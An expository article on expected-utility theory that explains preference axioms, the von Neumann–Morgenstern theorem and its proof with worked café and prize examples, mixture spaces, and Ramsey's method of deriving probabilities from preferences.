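# What expected-utility representations require of preferences, and whether a utility function can be attributed to an agent that never computes one

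## Preferences, lotteries and what a utility function is

In economics, decision theory and game theory, a utility function assigns a real number to each thing an agent might get, with higher numbers for things the agent prefers. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Researchers can't observe the numbers directly, but they can observe, or at least ask, which of two options the agent ranks higher. A representation theorem shows that if preferences satisfy certain conditions, then some function of a certain kind reproduces them. Many such theorems also show the converse, that only preferences which satisfy the conditions have such a function. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, a representation theorem gives the observable implications of a model with unobservable parts, and a uniqueness result, where there is one, shows how precisely the data determine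 those parts.

The best-known representation theorem, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, gives conditions under which an agent ranks risky options by expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. People often shorten the theorem to the claim that any agent with consistent preferences has a utility function and maximises its expected value. This version omits what the preferences have to be about and leaves open what "has" means when the agent has never calculated anything.

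### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a final result that an agent may care about, with no uncertainty left in it. For a customer who wants a drink at a station café, the outcomes might be getting tea, coffee or milk. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a stated probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the café has a faulty machine that delivers tea half the time and milk the other half, whichever button the customer presses. Using the machine is a lottery, written [0.5: tea, 0.5: milk] in the notation of *Utility Theory* (Wright 2014). Buying a cup of coffee at the counter is also a lottery, with probability 1 on coffee.

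An agent's preference relation, usually written ≿, holds between two options, X ≿ Y, when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, and is indifferent between them (X ~ Y) when both hold.

Nearly all of the theory assumes two conditions on this relation:

- *Completeness.* For any two options, the agent ranks at least one at least as high as the other. The customer violates completeness if she neither prefers coffee to milk, nor prefers milk to coffee, nor counts them as equally good. Indifference is compatible with completeness; having no ranking at all is not.
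- *Transitivity.* If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. The customer violates transitivity if she strictly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. No numbers can reproduce that cycle, because the number for tea would have to be greater than itself.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives several reasons for care in inferring an agent's preferences directly from her choices, as economists often do. If "prefers" referred only to choices the agent has made, completeness would fail, since nobody has faced every pair of options. So the relation has to cover what the agent would choose. Even then, a single choice does not distinguish preference from indifference, because an indifferent agent still has to pick something. The agent may also be wrong about the options. Someone who takes the apple because she believes the banana is made of wax has not shown that she prefers apples to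 bananas. The book therefore distinguishes an agent's dispositions to choose from her current ranking of the options, given what she believes and wants. The theorems take a preference relation as given and hold under either reading.

### Scoring a finite ranking

With finitely many outcomes, a utility function requires only that the agent's preferences be complete and transitive. One such function assigns each outcome the number of outcomes that the agent ranks no higher than it.

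**Theorem.** Let X be a finite set of outcomes and ≿ a complete and transitive preference relation on it. For each outcome x, let u(x) be the number of outcomes z in X for which x ≿ z. Then x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y).

**Proof.** Suppose x ≿ y. If an outcome z counts towards the score of y, then y ≿ z. By transitivity x ≿ z, so z also counts towards the score of x. Hence u(x) ≥ u(y).

Now suppose that x ≿ y does not hold. Completeness gives y ≿ x, and by the same reasoning every outcome that counts towards the score of x also counts towards the score of y. But y counts towards its own score (completeness, applied to y and itself, gives y ≿ y) and does not count towards the score of x. So u(y) is greater than u(x) by at least 1, and u(x) ≥ u(y) fails. ∎

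If the customer ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. If she is indifferent between tea and coffee but prefers both to milk, the scores are 3, 3 and 1, with the equal scores representing her indifference.

Completeness and transitivity are necessary as well as sufficient, because the relation "greater than or equal to" on the real numbers has both properties, and so must any preference relation that a utility function reproduces. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* states both directions in one theorem and extends it to countable sets, whose members can be listed in an endless sequence. Counting the outcomes ranked no higher than a given one may no longer give a usable score for such sets. An agent who prefers larger integers, for example, ranks every integer above infinitely many others, so every score would be infinite. Voorneveld and Weibull (2016),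 in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, solve this by assigning weights to the outcomes: ½ to the first on the list, ¼ to the second, ⅛ to the third, and so on. The utility of an outcome is the total weight of everything the agent ranks no higher than it. This total never exceeds 1, and a strictly better outcome always has a larger total because it includes everything counted for the worse outcome plus its own weight. Both methods work because a better option has a larger set of options below it, so any reasonable measure of that set's size can serve as a utility function. Uncountable sets need an extra condition, since they allow complete and transitive rankings that no real-valued function reproduces.

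The counting score is a utility function in a weak sense, because only the order of its numbers carries information. Economists call such a utility function ordinal. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives tea, coffee and milk the scores 3, 2 and 1, then points out that 100, 0 and −8 would do equally well. In general, if u reproduces a preference relation, then so does f applied to u, for any strictly increasing function f.

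The gaps between counting scores mean little, because they change with the menu. If the menu also includes orange juice, which the customer ranks between coffee and milk, the scores become 4 for tea, 3 for coffee, 2 for juice and 1 for milk. The gap between coffee and milk has doubled from 1 to 2, although the customer feels the same about both drinks as before.

### Why a ranking of sure outcomes cannot give expected utility

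Let A, B and C be three outcomes, and let the agent rank A above B and B above C. The scores (10, 1, 0) reproduce this ranking, and so do the scores (10, 9, 0). Now offer the agent a choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The expected score of the gamble is the same under both assignments:

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The agent should take the gamble under the first assignment, where B scores 1, but choose B under the second, where B scores 9, even though both assignments correctly describe how the agent ranks A, B and C.

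The same is true at other odds. If the gamble gives A with probability p and C otherwise, its expected score is 10p, and B can have any score between 0 and 10 without changing the ranking. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, some of those scores are below 10p and others are above it, so the ranking of the sure outcomes never determines the choice between B and a gamble on A and C. The comparisons it does determine are obvious without a theory. For example, a 60 per cent chance of A (otherwise C) has a higher expected score than a 50 per cent chance of A (otherwise C) under any assignment that puts A above C.

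*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a case with the same structure and higher stakes. Someone hungry has found a mushroom that may be poisonous. If she eats it, she will end up either satisfied or dead, and if she leaves it, she will stay hungry. She prefers being satisfied to being hungry, and being hungry to being dead, but this ranking and the probability of poison are not enough to determine whether she should eat it. She also needs to know how much worse being dead is than being hungry, compared with how much better being satisfied is than being hungry.

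The missing information is a ratio of differences. With the scores (10, 1, 0), the step from B up to A is nine times the step from C up to B, while with (10, 9, 0) it is one ninth of it. A utility function is cardinal when such ratios are meaningful, so that only the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit work the same way, and measurement theorists call them interval scales. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, so the "twice" depends on the scale. Equal differences remain equal on both scales, since the rises from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are each a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* add calendar years as an example, since the Christian and Buddhist calendars count from different starting points. Length has a natural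 zero, so an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches.

Expected utility requires only an interval scale. If the utility function u is replaced by v = a·u + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number, the lotteries keep the same order. This is because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b, for every lottery. For example, doubling the scores (10, 1, 0) and adding 3 gives (23, 5, 3). The even chance of A or C then has an expected utility of 13, compared with 5 for B, so the gamble still ranks higher.

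Choices among sure outcomes do not fix the ratio, so something else has to. We can set the customer's utility for tea at 1 and for coffee at 0, since the unit and zero are arbitrary. Her utility for milk might then be −1 or −7, and both fit her ranking. Her choice between the faulty machine and a coffee from the counter can distinguish the two. If milk is at −1, an even chance of tea or milk has an expected utility of 0, and she should be indifferent. If milk is at −7, the same gamble has an expected utility of −3, and she should buy the coffee. She should prefer the machine only if its chance of delivering tea is above seven in eight.

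Preferences over lotteries must therefore be part of the data. An agent with preferences only over sure outcomes has at most an ordinal utility function, and "maximises expected utility" has no definite meaning for it. Completeness and transitivity over lotteries are not enough for an expected-utility representation, because an agent could satisfy both while ranking lotteries by some rule other than their average utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change which of the two the agent prefers) and continuity (no option is so good or so bad that every chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else).

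The enlarged data set has to cover everything the agent cares about, including options that are harder to imagine choosing between than a coffee and a faulty machine. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who wants peace in Syria and also wants to be able to play the piano. Her utilities depend in part on how she ranks peace in Syria for certain against a lottery with a one-in-four chance of peace and a three-in-four chance of piano skills. Nobody will ever face that choice. An actual offer would change her beliefs about the world, so her answer might no longer reflect her earlier ranking. The book therefore holds that von Neumann's method derives utilities, at best, from an agent's current ranking of the options, which is a more secure basis than predictions of what she would choose if someone made the offer.

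### From Pareto to von Neumann and Morgenstern

Doubts about numerical utility are older than the theorem. At the beginning of the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others, known as the ordinalists, argued that people's choices are the only secure evidence about utility. If a customer chooses tea over coffee, an observer may conclude that tea has more utility for her, but the ordinalists saw no choice that could show that it has twice as much. Their argument drew on positivism, a movement in science and philosophy that rejected as meaningless any statement that nobody could verify or falsify. *Expected utility* (Quiggin 2002) recounts that by the 1930s and 1940s economists had rebuilt their subject on preferences and seemed to have eliminated utility for good, along with the tie between classical economics and utilitarianism.

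The loss of utility as a quantity mattered little to the theory of consumers who choose among sure bundles of goods, because that theory uses only the order of the bundles. The loss was severe for the theory of choice under uncertainty, because utilities can't be averaged unless they are quantities.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already noticed in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more than how she ranks the outcomes, and he used those choices to derive both her probabilities and her utilities. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and, with Morgenstern, published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which the probabilities are given at the start. Cardinal utility thus returned soon after economists had abandoned it, and it met the ordinalists' own standard, since the evidence for the numbers was still the agent's preferences.

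Few philosophers or psychologists now accept the positivism behind the ordinalists' doubts. Psychologists found that they could hardly explain the behaviour of even simple animals without inner states such as goals and perceptions. But one of the ordinalists' questions remains, which is what makes it correct to assign an agent a particular degree of belief or utility. If she believes to degree ½ that it will rain, or her utility for coffee is 5, the number is not written in her head, so some fact about her that is not itself a number must make it correct.

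### Three things that "has a utility function" can mean

Suppose three customers at the café each prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and each chooses coffee over an even chance of tea or milk. Scores of 10 for tea, 9 for coffee and 0 for milk fit all three customers, though they arrive at their choices in different ways.

Anna carries a card that lists every pair of options at the café, with one option in each pair underlined, and she always orders the underlined one. There are no scores on the card or in Anna's head, but her preferences are *representable*, which means that some utility function reproduces them, however they arise. The counting theorem guarantees such a function for the sure drinks as long as the preferences marked on the card are complete and transitive. Her preferences over gambles must also meet the further conditions.

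Ben has a strong craving for tea, a nearly as strong craving for coffee, and none for milk. Without calculating anything, he feels a stronger desire for a guaranteed coffee than for the machine, so he chooses the coffee. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly describes getting out of bed as a sense of duty that was stronger than the desire to stay. If the strengths of Ben's cravings are real states of him, and his choice would shift if one of them weakened, then he has an *encoded* utility, meaning that a state inside the agent carries the values and influences what the agent does.

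Clara writes 10, 9 and 0 next to the three drinks, calculates that the machine is worth 5, and orders the coffee because 5 is less than 9. This is *explicit computation*, in which the agent calculates and compares numbers for her options when she chooses.

An agent can fit one of these descriptions but not another. A utility function can represent Anna's choices even though she neither encodes nor computes one. Clara calculates before each choice, but she might multiply carelessly, so that her choices over a month fit no utility function. Ben's cravings influence his orders, but habit or the length of the queue may too, and the resulting pattern may break transitivity.

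A representation theorem shows that there is a function with certain properties that represents an agent's preferences. Wright accordingly writes that rational agents ought to act "as if" they were maximising the expected value of a function. Economists and philosophers disagree over whether being representable in this way is enough for Anna to have a utility function, or whether only agents more like Ben or Clara have one.

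## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: axioms, proof and a worked example

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented by the expected value of a utility function if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

### Mixing lotteries

Both added axioms are about mixtures. If P and Q are lotteries and a is a probability, then aP + (1 − a)Q is the lottery that leads to P with probability a and to Q otherwise. Let P be a drink from the café's faulty machine, which is equally likely to give tea or milk, and let Q be a coffee from the counter. A customer who tosses a fair coin to decide between them faces ½P + ½Q, which gives her tea with probability ¼, milk with probability ¼ and coffee with probability ½.

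The theory treats this two-stage procedure as equivalent to a single draw with the same probabilities. *Preference*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, makes this equivalence a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* instead builds it into the definition of a lottery, which assigns probabilities to outcomes and leaves out the stages. This definition assumes that the agent can work out the overall probabilities and cares only about what she ends up with, unlike a customer who enjoys the suspense of the coin toss.

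### The four axioms

Let P, Q and R be any lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and let P ≺ Q mean that Q ≻ P.

- *Completeness.* P ≿ Q or Q ≿ P.
- *Transitivity.* If P ≿ Q and Q ≿ R, then P ≿ R.
- *Independence.* For every probability a above 0, P ≿ Q if and only if aP + (1 − a)R ≿ aQ + (1 − a)R.
- *Continuity.* If P ≺ Q ≺ R, then there are probabilities a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that aP + (1 − a)R ≺ Q ≺ bP + (1 − b)R.

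Completeness and transitivity are the conditions from the finite ranking, now applied to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes.

To illustrate independence, suppose the customer prefers tea to coffee, and the café tosses a coin. On tails she gets milk, whichever drink she chose. On heads she gets tea or coffee, and she must choose which before the toss. Independence requires her to choose tea. The milk is the same in both plans, and she never gets it together with the tea or the coffee, so how well it would go with either is irrelevant. MIT OpenCourseWare interprets the axiom as a kind of consistency over time, in which the customer's choice before the toss matches the one she would make after seeing heads.

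The independence axiom needs its "if and only if", because *Preference* gives only the direction from P ≿ Q to the corresponding ranking of the mixtures, which is slightly too weak. Consider a customer who prefers tea for certain to everything else, but is indifferent between all lotteries over tea and milk that leave any chance of milk. A 0.99 chance of tea is no better to her than a 0.01 chance. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies one-way independence because mixing never turns a worse option into a strictly better one. Continuity never applies to her, because it concerns three strictly ranked options and her ranking has only two levels. Yet expected utility cannot represent her ranking, since any utility function that puts tea above milk also gives the 0.99 chance a higher expected utility than the 0.01 chance. The other direction of independence excludes her. She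 counts an even chance of tea or milk as no better than milk, so she would have to count tea as no better than milk, but she prefers tea.

Continuity limits how much one outcome can dominate the others. Its first half implies that, however good R is, a gamble with a small enough chance of R, and P otherwise, is worse than Q. Its second half implies that, however bad P is, a gamble with a small enough chance of P, and R otherwise, is better than Q. Someone who drives across town to return a library book accepts a small chance of a fatal crash for a small benefit, although people sometimes say that no convenience could be worth any risk of death.

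The preferences in this axiom must be strict. Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* prints it with "at least as good as" in place of "better than", while still requiring a and b to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser prefers tea to milk, and let P be milk and Q and R both be tea. The axiom then requires some lottery with a positive chance of milk to be at least as good as tea for certain, but for this agent no such lottery exists. The same problem arises whenever an agent strictly prefers one option to another, so an axiom that is supposed to be necessary for expected utility would exclude every maximiser except those who are indifferent among all options. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) also uses weak preferences, but avoids this problem by letting the mixing probability be 0 or 1. Its version requires that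 if P ≿ Q ≿ R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. When Q ties with P or R, the tied option itself is the mixture.

### The theorem in both directions

**Theorem.** Let ≿ be a preference relation over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, and let P(x) be the probability that P gives to x. The relation satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that for all lotteries P and Q

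P ≿ Q if and only if P(x₁)u(x₁) + … + P(xₙ)u(xₙ) ≥ Q(x₁)u(x₁) + … + Q(xₙ)u(xₙ).

A second function v represents the same preferences if and only if v = c·u + d for some positive number c and some number d.

The theorem is useful for testing because it holds in both directions. As Lopez-Wild explains, a researcher who wants to know whether people act as if they maximised expected utility can check the axioms instead of searching through utility functions. A suitable function exists if and only if a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms.

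For the "only if" direction, suppose some u represents the preferences, and let U(P) be the expected utility of P. Completeness and transitivity hold for the same reason as in the finite ranking. Independence holds because U(aP + (1 − a)R) − U(aQ + (1 − a)R) = a(U(P) − U(Q)), so the two differences have the same sign. For continuity, let U(P) < U(Q) < U(R). As the weight on P rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of the mixture of P and R falls linearly from U(R) to U(P), so it is above U(Q) when the weight is close enough to 0 and below U(Q) when the weight is close enough to 1.

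### Proof that the axioms are enough

To prove the other direction, we must construct u from the preferences. The main idea is to compare every option with gambles on the best and worst outcomes. The argument follows *Expected Utility* (MIT OpenCourseWare and Denti, 2015), except that the second step works directly from the strict form of continuity.

Since there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome B and a worst outcome W. B for certain is at least as good as any lottery, because we can replace the lottery's outcomes with B one at a time. By independence, no replacement makes the lottery worse, and after the last one the agent has B for certain. Replacing the outcomes with W instead shows that every lottery is at least as good as W for certain. If B ~ W, the agent is therefore indifferent between all lotteries, and a utility function that gives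 every outcome 0 represents her preferences. For the rest of the proof, we assume B ≻ W and write M(t) for the lottery that gives B with probability t and W with probability 1 − t.

*Step 1. A higher chance of the better prize is better.* Let t > s, and let one spin of a wheel of fortune decide both M(t) and M(s). A share s of the wheel pays B in both lotteries, and a share 1 − t pays W in both. On the remaining share, t − s, M(t) pays B and M(s) pays W. The common parts act as the third lottery in the independence axiom, so B ≻ W implies M(t) ≻ M(s).

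*Step 2. Each lottery matches exactly one mixture of best and worst.* A lottery as good as B matches M(1), and one as good as W matches M(0). Now let Q be worse than B and better than W. The values of t for which M(t) is no better than Q include 0 but not 1, and by step 1 they form an unbroken stretch starting at 0. Let p be the point where the stretch ends.

If M(p) were worse than Q, then M(p) ≺ Q ≺ B, and by continuity some mixture of M(p) with a little of B would still be worse than Q. But that mixture is M(t) for some t above p, beyond the end of the stretch. If M(p) were better than Q, then W ≺ Q ≺ M(p), and by continuity some mixture of M(p) with a little of W would still be better than Q. That mixture is M(t) for some t below p, so the stretch would have ended earlier. Both cases are impossible, so by completeness M(p) ~ Q. No other t gives M(t) ~ Q, because by step 1 every other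 mixture is strictly better or strictly worse than M(p).

*Step 3. The matching probability is the utility.* Let U(P) be the value of t for which P ~ M(t). By transitivity, P ≿ Q exactly when M(U(P)) ≿ M(U(Q)), and by step 1 this happens exactly when U(P) ≥ U(Q). So far, we have shown only that U orders the lotteries correctly.

*Step 4. Utility is linear in the probabilities.* Take the mixture aP + (1 − a)Q. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing P in it with M(U(P)), and then to replacing Q with M(U(Q)). Transitivity joins the two replacements together. The result is a two-stage lottery that can only end in B or W, and its overall chance of B is aU(P) + (1 − a)U(Q). Reducing the two stages to one gives

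U(aP + (1 − a)Q) = aU(P) + (1 − a)U(Q).

*Step 5. Linearity gives the expectation.* Any lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, and we can build it by mixing in one outcome at a time. Let u(x) be the utility of getting x for certain. Applying step 4 at each stage gives U(P) = P(x₁)u(x₁) + … + P(xₙ)u(xₙ), which is the expected value of u. This step needs no further axiom. ∎

The proof also shows where the averaging comes from, although none of the axioms assumes it. On the scale from 0 to 1, the utility of an outcome is the probability of B that the agent counts as equally good. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results therefore gives the overall chance of B in a two-stage gamble.

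Researchers have also checked the theorem by computer, using programs that verify every inference in a proof. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, proved in Isabelle/HOL that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for an expected-utility representation. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean 4 to verify the existence and uniqueness of the utility function.

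### A trip, a book or nothing

Suppose an agent can win a trip, a book or nothing, and prefers the trip to the book and the book to nothing. We set the utility of the trip at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. To find the utility of the book, we offer her a choice between the book for certain and a lottery that gives her either the trip or nothing, and vary the probability of the trip until she is indifferent.

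She only has to make choices, not report how strongly she wants anything. She takes the book over a 0.5 chance of the trip but takes the gamble when the chance is 0.75, so the book's utility is between 0.5 and 0.75. She then takes the gamble at 0.625 and the book at 0.5625. Each question halves the interval, and ten questions reduce its width to less than 0.001. If her answers converge on 0.6, the book is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of the trip, so its utility is 0.6.

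The theorem now makes a prediction about a choice she has not yet faced. One ticket gives a 0.5 chance of the trip and the other a 0.8 chance of the book, with nothing otherwise in both cases. Their expected utilities are

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 for the trip ticket and

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48 for the book ticket.

She should prefer the trip ticket, although it is more likely to leave her with nothing.

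We can check this without mentioning utility. She is indifferent between the book and a 0.6 chance of the trip, so by independence she is indifferent to swapping one for the other in the second ticket. That ticket then gives her a 0.8 chance of a 0.6 chance of the trip, which reduces to a 0.48 chance. By step 1 she prefers a 0.5 chance of the trip to a 0.48 chance, so by transitivity she prefers the first ticket to the original second one. If her earlier answers were accurate and she still chooses the second ticket, her preferences break at least one axiom.

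The method assumes that she maximises expected utility to find her utilities, which may seem circular. *Preference* replies that measuring anything unobservable requires an assumption about how it relates to things we can observe. The assumption can also turn out to be false. An agent might prefer the trip to the book, but prefer the book to every gamble on the trip, however good the odds. Then no chance of the trip matches the book, and the method gives no utility for the book. Even when the method does give a utility, later choices, such as the one between the two tickets, can contradict it.

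The two outcomes that fix the scale don't have to be the best and the worst. Suppose the agent prefers a car to the trip, and is indifferent between the trip for certain and a ¼ chance of the car, with nothing otherwise. Then 1 = ¼ × u(car), so the car has utility 4. The same method works for an outcome worse than nothing, such as a parking fine. If she is indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of the trip and a 0.8 chance of the fine, then 0.2 + 0.8 × u(fine) = 0, so the fine has utility −0.25.

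With only three prizes (the trip, the book and nothing), we can also draw her preferences over lotteries on a two-dimensional diagram, as MIT OpenCourseWare does. Each lottery is a point, with the chance of the book on the horizontal axis and the chance of the trip on the vertical axis. The book for certain is at (1, 0), and the equally good 0.6 chance of the trip is at (0, 0.6). Every point on the straight line between them is a mixture of the two, so by independence it is equally good too. Mixing each point on this line with nothing, in the same proportion, gives a parallel line closer to the origin. The ticket for a 0.8 chance of the book is at (0.8, 0), and the parallel line through it meets the vertical axis at 0.48. The trip ticket is above that line, at (0, 0.5), so she prefers it.

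Independence therefore makes the agent's indifference curves straight and parallel. In this example, each curve has the equation 0.6 × (chance of the book) + 1 × (chance of the trip) = constant, where 0.6 and 1 are the utilities of the book and the trip.

### Why only the zero and the unit are free

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged. The theorem's uniqueness claim is that no other change does. Suppose v also represents the agent's preferences. Each outcome x is exactly as good as M(u(x)), so v has to give the two the same expected value:

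v(x) = u(x)·v(B) + (1 − u(x))·v(W) = (v(B) − v(W))·u(x) + v(W).

This has the form c·u(x) + d, where c is v(B) − v(W), which is positive because B ≻ W, and d is v(W). Once we choose the numbers for the best and worst outcomes, the agent's preferences determine the numbers for all other outcomes.

For example, if the trip scores 100 and getting nothing scores 20, the book must score 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. The trip ticket then has an expected utility of 60 and the book ticket 58.4, so she still prefers the trip ticket.

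A nonlinear change to the scale can preserve the order of the sure outcomes but represent different preferences over lotteries. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the square root as an example. Here it leaves the trip at 1 and getting nothing at 0, and raises the book from 0.6 to about 0.77, so the order stays the same. But the book ticket now has an expected score of about 0.62, against 0.50 for the trip ticket, so the new function wrongly predicts that this agent prefers the book ticket.

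### What the numbers do not mean

The book's utility of 0.6, on a scale where the trip has 1, describes which gambles the agent accepts. The procedure does not measure pleasure. She may want the book for a friend in hospital, or because she feels she ought to read it, and she would get the same 0.6 as someone who expects to enjoy it, provided they make the same choices. The gap in utility between nothing and the book is 0.6, and between the book and the trip 0.4, but this does not show that the first step is one and a half times as enjoyable as the second. We assign the trip a higher utility than the book because she prefers it, so the numbers do not by themselves explain that preference.

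For the same reason, her utilities already include her attitude to risk. An adviser who tells her to take the book ticket because she is cautious and it is more likely to pay out is counting her caution twice. If she were more cautious about gambling on the trip, she would have demanded a better chance of it, say 0.7, before giving up the book. The book ticket's expected utility would then have been 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, more than the trip ticket's 0.50, and the theory would have recommended it without any correction for risk.

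Suppose someone is indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. If £100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, then £40 has utility ½ for her. She may value extra pounds less once she has the first 40, or she may dislike gambling, but her choice and the utility are the same in both cases. A utility function can't capture every attitude to risk, however, because some attitudes violate independence, and preferences that violate it have no expected-utility representation.

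The numbers also can't be compared between people. Suppose a second agent's utilities are also 1 for the trip and 0 for nothing, but he is indifferent between the book and a 0.3 chance of the trip. His utility for the book is then 0.3 and the first agent's is 0.6, but this doesn't mean that she values the book twice as much as he does. He may care far more than she does about all three outcomes. If someone had one book to give away and used these figures to decide where it would add the most utility, she would get it. But multiplying all his utilities by 10 represents his preferences equally well, and he would then get the book, by 3 to 0.6. We could set everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, but that rule would need its own justification, because the theorem treats each agent separately. We can still compare the gambles they would accept, since she requires a better chance of the trip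 than he does before she will give up the book.

### Herstein and Milnor's mixture spaces

The proof uses only two properties of lotteries, that the agent can mix them in any proportion and that mixing follows the usual arithmetic. In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor used this fact to generalize the theorem. They defined a mixture set, now usually called a mixture space, as any set with a mixing operation that satisfies three rules, where the weight is the share given to the first option. Mixing x with y at weight 1 gives x. Mixing x with y at weight a is the same as mixing y with x at weight 1 − a. And if we mix x with y at weight b, then mix the result with y at weight a, we get x and y mixed at weight ab.

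Herstein and Milnor proved that a preference relation on such a set has a linear utility function, meaning one that obeys the equation in step 4, if and only if it is complete and transitive and satisfies their versions of continuity and independence. Denti explains that they wanted to state continuity without first defining when two lotteries are close, so their version refers only to the mixing weights. For any x, y and z, the set of weights at which the mixture of x and y is at least as good as z must include its boundary points, and so must the set of weights at which z is at least as good as the mixture. Their independence axiom covers only even mixtures of equally good options: if x ~ y, then ½x + ½z ~ ½y + ½z. Assuming less makes their proof considerably harder. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem follows as a special case, because every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes.

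The general theorem also covers sets that have no best or worst option, such as lotteries over sums of money with no upper limit. Denti shows how to extend the proof to these sets, using the stronger independence axiom. The proof takes two reference options, one better than the other, and sets their utilities at 1 and 0. By the argument already given, any range of options that includes both references and has a best and a worst member has a linear utility function. Where two such ranges overlap, their functions agree, because the two references fix the unit and the zero. The functions therefore combine into a single function for the whole set.

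*Axioms for measuring utility on partial mixture sets* (O'Callaghan, 2018) extends the theorem to sets in which some mixtures are missing. Because fewer mixtures can be compared, the axioms have to be stronger than Herstein and Milnor's to give the same kind of utility function.

A mixture space does not have to involve chance. Drinks made from coffee and milk also form one, with the proportions as weights, and the theorem applies to anyone whose ranking of them satisfies the axioms. But independence is implausible here, because it implies that a customer who prefers black coffee to milk also prefers black coffee to a half-and-half mixture, and many people like their coffee with milk. The two ingredients affect each other in a cup, whereas a lottery between them delivers only one.

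## Deriving probabilities as well as utilities from preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, but most real options don't come with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit, where the result depends on the weather. Even if she has good statistics for the region, she must judge how far to trust them and whether they apply today. Economists call a choice with known probabilities a choice under risk, and a choice like hers a choice under uncertainty.

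The mountaineer may stay in camp because she thinks a storm is likely or because she does not care much about the summit. Her choice depends on her beliefs and desires together, so an observer who wants to represent her as maximising expected utility has to separate the two. Several theorems show that this can be done from her preferences alone, given further assumptions about what she ranks and how she ranks it.

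### Ramsey's method

Ramsey measured utilities first and then used them to measure beliefs. His account in "Truth and Probability" is sketchy, but Elliott (2017) reconstructs the steps in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*. The agent who prefers a trip to a book and a book to nothing can serve as an example.

*Step 1. Find an even chance.* Choose a proposition that she doesn't care about in itself, for instance that the number of cars in a certain car park is even. Offer her two gambles. One gives her the trip if the number is even and nothing if it is odd, and the other swaps the prizes. Suppose she is indifferent between them, and let p be her degree of belief that the number is even. Then

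p·u(trip) + (1 − p)·u(nothing) = p·u(nothing) + (1 − p)·u(trip),

which simplifies to (2p − 1)(u(trip) − u(nothing)) = 0. She prefers the trip to nothing, so the second factor is not zero, and p must be ½.

*Step 2* compares differences in utility. For any outcomes A, B, C and D, if she is indifferent between "A if even, D if odd" and "B if even, C if odd", then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). The difference u(A) − u(B) therefore equals u(C) − u(D).

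*Step 3. Building the scale.* We assign the trip utility 1 and getting nothing utility 0. An outcome halfway between them in value has utility ½, one halfway between that and the trip has utility ¾, and so on. One of Ramsey's axioms guarantees a halfway outcome for every pair, so the agent must have preferences over infinitely many outcomes.

*Step 4. Measure other beliefs.* Suppose the book turns out to have utility 0.6, and she is indifferent between the book for certain and a gamble that gives her the trip if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Her degree of belief in rain is then

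(u(book) − u(nothing)) / (u(trip) − u(nothing)) = 0.6.

She may care about the rain itself, as long as the two prizes in this gamble include the weather, so that the first is a trip with rain and the second is no trip and no rain.

The car park in step 1 is different, because she must not care about it at all. Ramsey called such propositions *ethically neutral*. Elliott uses a gamble on whether puppies, but not kittens, spread disease to show why Ramsey needed them. If one prize is a puppy and the other a kitten, the truth of the proposition changes how good the prizes are, so her choice no longer depends only on how likely she thinks the proposition is.

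It is not obvious that any proposition is ethically neutral. Ramsey calls a basic proposition ethically neutral if the agent is indifferent between any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected that even the number of hairs on a politician's head matters in worlds where one has bet on it. Elliott replies that two worlds that differ only in the number of hairs have the same payouts, so the bet gives the agent no reason to prefer either. But this reply works only if basic facts can vary one at a time, as in the early Wittgenstein's logical atomism, which few philosophers now accept. Elliott therefore proves new Ramsey-style theorems that do not require neutral propositions.

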